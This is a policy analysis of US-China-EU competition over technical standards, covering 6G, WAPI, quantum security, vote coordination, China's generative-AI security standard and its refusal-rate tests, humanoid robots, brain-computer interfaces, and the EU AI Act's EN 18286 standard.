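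Groenewegen-Lau argued that a shared standard is profitable because a company can sell the same equipment everywhere. But the United States had shut Huawei out of its networks, several European countries were restricting it, and China was giving foreign suppliers a shrinking share of its own networks. If Huawei and Ericsson can each sell only to opposite halves of the world, they have less reason to compromise on a common design. He expected any split to produce two blocs, since most countries are too small to dictate a standard. In the worst case, travellers would need a different phone for each bloc, and a connected device made for Europe would not work on a Chinese-style network.

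He saw early signs of such blocs. The American-led Next G Alliance admitted European companies but no Chinese ones except Huawei's US subsidiary. The EU had left Chinese partners out of its main 6G research project, after including them in its 5G work. A think tank under MIIT wanted China to found an international association to win over Europe. China's market was also big enough for it to set its own standard, as it had done for 3G with TD-SCDMA, although that had left China Mobile at a disadvantage.

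Groenewegen-Lau still thought a single standard had a fair chance. Chinese companies want to sell abroad, and in 2020 Washington had explicitly allowed American companies to attend 5G standards meetings with Huawei. He advised Europe to aim for a global standard as long as it respected European principles on privacy and internet governance.

So far the evidence favours his more hopeful scenario. In December 2023 the regional organisations behind 3GPP, including China's CCSA and the American industry body ATIS, committed to writing the 6G specifications together. ATIS also runs the Next G Alliance, which he saw as the core of a Western bloc. 3GPP began its 6G studies in 2025.

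China is still taking part in that process and preparing for it. CCSA's first newsletter of 2026 reported the completion of three research projects meant to supply technology for 6G standards, and a delegation to South Korea for a regular meeting with Japanese and Korean counterparts. In September 2024 the ITU accepted three Chinese proposals related to 6G for further study, according to Clingendael. These proposals matter less than they might seem to, because the ITU only sets requirements for each mobile generation and approves the standards 3GPP writes.

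The hardest decisions on 6G are still ahead. Groenewegen-Lau mentioned a proposed deadline of around 2025, but 3GPP does not expect to finish its first 6G specifications until near the end of the decade. His economic argument also still holds, because the markets for network equipment have not reopened. Even if companies agree on one standard, governments could let them sell only to their own side.

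### WAPI and quantum-resistant security

A wireless network has to check who is connecting and encrypt what they send, because anyone nearby can pick up the signal. WAPI, short for WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure, is China's alternative to the security built into Wi-Fi. The device and the access point each present a digital certificate, and a separate server checks both. WAPI originally used a Chinese cipher that Beijing kept secret, so foreign manufacturers had to work with approved Chinese companies to obtain it.

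China issued WAPI, a security standard for Wi-Fi, as a national standard in 2003 and planned to make it compulsory, but shelved the requirement in 2004 after American objections. In 2006 the national members of ISO and IEC rejected WAPI as an international standard and approved a rival from the IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States. China complained that the process had been unfair. A second attempt to win international approval some years later also failed.

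Chinese regulators got WAPI into many phones sold in China, and the large home market kept it in use, but Voo and Creemers count it among the Chinese standards that never took off internationally. They add that it performs slightly better than Wi-Fi's standard but protects privacy less well.

At a 2024 ISO meeting in Stockholm, Chinese participants proposed a security protocol related to WAPI and designed to withstand a quantum computer, which could in theory break much of today's encryption. Chinese state media presented this as a victory over the United States. MERICS's *US-China competition could lead to sub-par quantum tech standards* noted that ISO had accepted the protocol only "for exploration", well short of adopting it.

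There are two main ways to protect communications from quantum computers. Post-quantum cryptography replaces today's algorithms with ones that a quantum computer should not be able to break, and it runs on ordinary equipment. Quantum key distribution uses light particles to share a secret key, so that an eavesdropper would disturb the signal and be detected. The US standards institute NIST leads on the first approach, while China has concentrated on the second. MERICS says the two approaches would ideally work together.

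Hmaidi of MERICS feared that rivalry between the United States and China would produce some quantum technology standards too early and make others worse than they could have been. Chinese representatives chaired the international working group on quantum technologies, so the United States pushed for a new joint committee before experts had fully defined the field. China responded with more support for companies that attend standards meetings. Hmaidi argued that each country wanted the standards to reflect its own approach, which left no room to discuss technical merit.

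This complaint differs from the usual one about China because it holds both governments responsible. It also resembles the Carnegie analysts' warning about premature standards within China. Hmaidi did not name a quantum standard that had already suffered, so for now the harm remains a forecast. The competition has continued, though, and ANSI (2026) lists a new MIIT committee on quantum information standards among its summer headlines.

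### Does China abuse the process?

*The tech standards that shape the future*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), concludes that China has largely played by the rules. Chinese companies argue for proposals that suit them, as Western companies do, and have gained influence mostly because their technology has improved. ECFR treats China's attempts to remodel internet governance and some cases of coordinated voting as exceptions.

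The most serious charge against China is that it coordinates votes with other countries. Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, so China needs allies to get a standard through. Clingendael says the rules forbid countries from aligning their votes, but that European and other practitioners report that it happens. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the bodies publish little about who voted for what. Voo and Creemers reply that American institutions once accused European companies of the same thing, and that Chinese proposals often succeed because they are good enough.

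MERICS gives the example of a 2016 vote in which companies chose between a Huawei technology and a Qualcomm one for part of the 5G standard. Huawei narrowly lost. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, had voted for Qualcomm and, according to von Carnap and colleagues, later had to apologise in public. Chinese companies were evidently free to vote against each other at the time, but fewer of them may want to after that apology.

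ECFR argues more generally that a standard spreads only if companies in many countries gain from using it, which makes it hard to impose one for political reasons. The failures of WAPI and TD-SCDMA abroad support this. The United States Studies Centre also found that in 2022 American companies regarded ISO and IEC as robust but had more doubts about the ITU.

Voo and Creemers found the risks from China's role in standards "more asserted than they are demonstrated". That was a fair judgement in 2021 and later evidence has not overturned it, but it applies less well to new technologies with no established rival, where a Chinese standard could spread through exports to developing countries before anyone else has written one. In facial recognition, for example, Chinese editors were in charge of all 12 projects that one ITU group had under way on visual surveillance and related services. But an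 American-led group in ISO and IEC had already published 131 standards on biometrics, many of which could also serve surveillance.

Governments can refuse such standards more easily than they could refuse the Internet Protocol, because two countries can use different rules for facial recognition and still exchange email. Voo and Creemers therefore recommend regulation, which lets Europe keep discriminatory or insecure products off its market whichever standard they follow.

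## Artificial intelligence standards and the European standards bodies

The EU now regulates AI much as Voo and Creemers recommended, and China regulates it too. Both leave much of the technical detail to standards, so the people who draft the standards help decide what the rules mean in practice.

### How China writes its AI standards

Most of China's AI standards come from two national committees: TC28, which covers information technology, and TC260, the cybersecurity committee that moved some of its work to a group without foreign members. Zhu (2024), in *China's approach to AI standardisation*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, found that the China Electronics Standardisation Institute (CESI) runs the secretariats of both. Although CESI belongs to MIIT, research institutes and private companies had drafted all the national AI standards Zhu examined, which fits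 what Clingendael calls orchestration.

Large companies also set standards without a committee. The government has picked 23 of them as a "national AI team", including Baidu for autonomous driving and Tencent for medical imaging, and has given some of them resources such as test sites and public medical data. In return, they open their software tools, data and computing power to smaller firms. Zhu argues that the smaller firms come to depend on these platforms, and that the large companies' technical choices therefore become standard across the industry.

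In a 2018 white paper, CESI argued that international work on AI standards was so new that China could lead it by moving quickly. In 2020, five government bodies issued guidelines that divided the field into eight areas, from terminology to security and ethics, and planned an initial system of standards by 2023. MIIT and three other bodies issued a new version in 2024, with targets of more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 and Chinese participation in over 20 international ones. Like the Outline's targets, these are targets for output, which give officials an incentive to publish in bulk.

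### A chatbot standard, from text to enforcement

China's rules for chatbots show how a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. In 2023 seven government departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI. Companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures did not specify how to test a model, so TC260 published *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* in early 2024. According to Zhu, it lists five kinds of risk: violating "core socialist values", discrimination, breaking commercial law, infringing other people's rights, and failing to meet the special needs of services such as medical information.

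The document sets numerical limits for these risks. If more than 5 percent of a source's material is illegal or harmful, the company must not collect training data from it. The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions, all of which it ought to refuse. A chatbot can't pass by refusing everything, because there is another set of questions that it ought to answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. Some of them are about China's political system and history.

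The company sends its test results to the regulator when it applies to register. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, regulators acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including unregistered services. The campaign is good evidence that they enforce registration, but much weaker evidence that they check whether a registered chatbot still meets the 90 percent threshold a year later.

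The 2024 document that Zhu calls a national standard was at that point only a technical document of the committee. In 2025, SAMR and SAC issued a voluntary national standard based on it. Its practical force comes from the registration system. China has made some other AI standards compulsory, such as one on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025.

The 2024 text requires a company that builds its service on someone else's model to use a registered one. For foreign companies, this clause matters more than the thresholds because it bars unregistered European and American models from public chatbots in China, however well they perform in the tests.

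### SC 42, the ITU and a new organisation in Shanghai

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, three months after CESI's white paper. The United States runs its secretariat, but its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei at the time. A Chinese expert has led the working group on computational methods, and China led the drafting of ISO/IEC 5392, a reference architecture for knowledge engineering. China is an active member, but these posts do not give it control of the committee, in which dozens of countries take part.

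Zhu expected ISO and IEC to become less important in AI as governments turned to US-China talks and new forums such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit. That seems doubtful, because such meetings produce declarations, while engineers need specifications to build to, and SC 42 still writes those.

In July 2026, 29 countries of the Global South signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) lists cooperation on standards as one of the organisation's pillars. The day after the signing, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference there, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) records his call to align AI governance rules and technical standards. If the organisation's members later adopt Chinese AI standards together, it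 could achieve the kind of joint adoption that the proposed Belt and Road standards forum never did. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China doubts that the organisation has real traction yet. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, she noted that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been particularly successful.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in the same collection, examined what Xi meant by control. His comments were his first known reference to the danger of people losing control of AI systems. But she cautioned that "controllable", a favourite word in Chinese AI policy, can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Her caution also applies to standards, because European and Chinese delegates could agree that AI must be controllable but disagree about how to test for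 it.

### Robots and brain-computer interfaces

MERICS's report on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines, presents standards mainly as a way to reduce waste. Around 150 Chinese companies make humanoid robots, but together they built only 12,800 in 2025. MERICS blames a lack of standardisation for part of the industry's "involution", the Chinese term for self-defeating competition at low profits. Companies also struggle to share training data because their hardware and software differ so much. MIIT has set up a committee on humanoid robots, and MERICS thinks this may force weaker firms out of the market.

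The committee has moved fast. SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* reports that it released a framework for the whole industry in February 2026, with contributions from more than 120 organisations. Whether the standards drive many firms out of the market will depend on what they require. Common connectors and data formats would help small firms, since they could buy parts instead of designing them, but demanding performance thresholds would force some to close. The Carnegie analysts' worry about early standards is more pressing here than in most fields because developers still disagree about how a robot's "brain" should work. A data format that suits today's preferred method could work poorly with the next one.

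China is working on standards for brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a device, both at home and abroad. TechNode's *China issues first industry standard for brain computer interface medical devices* (2025) describes a terminology standard in force since January 2026, and CGTN (2026) reported further national standards that April. According to MERICS's *China's swift moves on brain-computer interfaces challenge Europe and the US*, China also wants to set vocabularies, data formats and reference architectures through the ITU and a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee.

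Of these, data formats probably matter most. A hospital that stores years of brain recordings in one format will hesitate to buy equipment that cannot read it, while competitors can easily adopt a shared vocabulary. China also has products to support its proposals. In March 2026 it became the first country to approve an implanted interface for commercial use, after the device helped 32 patients with spinal cord injuries move their hands again. MERICS advises Europe to invest more in its own companies, which is close to Lee's argument that standards achieve little without competitive products.

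### From the AI Act to a European standard

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, using software to rank job applicants is a high-risk use. A company that wants to sell such software in the EU must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act states these requirements only in broad terms. For example, the software must be accurate to an "appropriate" level, but the Act gives no figure.

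The Commission therefore asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply the detail. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, prepares a draft, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and companies that follow it benefit from the presumption of conformity.

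EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete this route. It covers the procedures a company needs to develop, test and monitor its AI systems responsibly.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission issues a new request and moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure and prepare to send the draft out for comment |
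| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

The early dates come from a timeline published by the Council of the EU, and the last two from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took almost three and a half years. It might have taken longer without the shortcut described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which lets a draft skip the final vote if the first round of comments and voting goes well. But the committee then leaves any remaining comments for the next edition, so companies may have to work with flaws that experts have already pointed out.

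Adopting an international standard word for word saves time, and it works well when the text only defines vocabulary or describes a method. CEN and CENELEC did this with ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms. They wrote their own text instead of adopting SC 42's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, because it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable in light of its own objectives. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The maker of the recruitment software might decide that unfairly rejecting some older applicants was a tolerable business risk, but European law does not leave that decision to the company. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, notes that the drafters had to consider international standards only where these were consistent with EU values and fundamental rights.

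Success in SC 42 can bring China only limited gains in Europe, because a Chinese-led standard would need approval from the European committee and then the Commission before it had any effect under the AI Act. American and European proposals need the same approvals. As a result, a company selling worldwide may need to follow both the European standard and the international one.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstated the standard's importance when it announced, "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 deals with how a company is run, and good procedures do not prove that a particular product is accurate or secure. Its legal effect may also be narrower than it looks, because the European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17.

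The standards for the products themselves are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) went out for comment only in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is forecast for publication in January 2027. The Commission must review both standards after publication.

Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before that date, postpones them and refers to the delayed preparation of standards. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery. China had no obvious role in the slow standard-setting that delayed these protections.

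### Who gets a vote in Europe

The Commission's 2022 standardisation strategy was partly a response to foreign influence in Europe's standards bodies, mainly ETSI. CEN and CENELEC work through national standards bodies, but companies, including non-European ones such as Huawei, can join ETSI directly and vote. The Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies that represent countries.

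The EU changed its standards law later that year. When the Commission requests a standard, only national standards bodies may now take the main decisions, such as accepting the request and adopting the finished standard. The Commission went further with AI and sent its 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC alone.

This limits the votes of foreign companies more than their access. An engineer at Huawei's German subsidiary can still apply to join a national delegation and argue for a proposal in JTC 21. Europe therefore keeps some foreign expertise, but it gave up much of the expertise at ETSI. ETSI had its own specialists in AI security and published a European standard on the subject, EN 304 223, in January 2026, a year before the CEN and CENELEC standard is forecast to appear. ETSI's task was somewhat easier, because its standard sets only baseline requirements and did not have to satisfy the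 AI Act. Still, the Commission could have used ETSI's experts and relied on the new voting rules to protect the outcome, since those rules already dealt with the problem it had identified.

In May 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, with a proposal planned for 2026, to speed up drafting and make it easier for small companies to take part. It also wants wider use of "common specifications", technical rules that it can write itself when standards are late or inadequate. The AI Act already contains this option. Wider use would make deadlines more credible, but the Commission has far fewer engineers than industry to write the rules, and Europe would move a little closer to the state-led model it criticises in China.

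### What the think tanks propose

MERICS made its fullest proposals on standards in *Competing with China in the digital age*, a 2020 chapter by Arcesati. Arcesati considered it normal for Chinese companies to take a larger part in international standards, and did not want Europe to copy China's state-led approach. She wanted the EU to treat standards as a strategic matter instead of a purely technical one, and to spend more on taking part in setting them. She also wanted European companies and governments to coordinate their lobbying in China and use existing channels, such as Germany's cooperation with China on smart manufacturing, to pursue European regulatory aims there. If China manipulated the process, she argued, the EU should be ready to "coerce and contain" it together with industry and like-minded countries.

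The 2022 strategy took up much of this advice, at least in its more strategic tone. The advice on manipulation is harder to follow because Arcesati did not specify what would count as manipulation or what Europe should do about it. Publishing how each country votes in standards bodies would be a sensible first step, since it would make coordinated voting easier to prove. ECFR found that China has largely played by the rules, which is a reason to aim any penalties at proven cases of manipulation rather than at Chinese participation in general.

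By 2026 Arcesati's emphasis had shifted to Europe's dependence on Chinese suppliers. In *EU*, a chapter for the European Think Tank Network on China, Arcesati (2026) warns that Europe is quickly falling behind in developing, using and setting standards for the most disruptive technologies, but she offers no proposal on standards. Her example of solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, helps explain why. More than 80 percent of Europe's inverters come from China, and manufacturers need remote access to maintain them. An inverter could meet every technical standard and its maker could still switch it off. A draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would let the Commission restrict such products because of who supplies them.

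In *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU* (Ifri, 2024), John Seaman puts more weight on cooperation. He accepts that Europe and China will compete over AI but argues that they need some common technical standards to work together on safety and avoid drifting further apart. He recommends concentrating international work in established bodies such as ISO and IEC, enforcing their rules against improper influence, and working more closely with the United States. He also wants China and the EU to state clearly how far foreign companies may take part in their domestic AI standards. This last proposal is the easiest to act on, and Europe is well placed to ask for it because its own voting restrictions are written into law. Foreign companies in China have often had to discover the limits for themselves.

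Common safety standards will be hardest to write where they involve values. No European regulator will accept "core socialist values" as a measure of safety, and Beijing will not drop them. Common measurement methods are more promising. Testers applying China's chatbot standard need a reliable way to sample questions and calculate how often a model refuses them, and European testers will face similar problems when they check accuracy and robustness. SC 42 could standardise the sampling and calculation methods while each government kept its own questions and pass mark.
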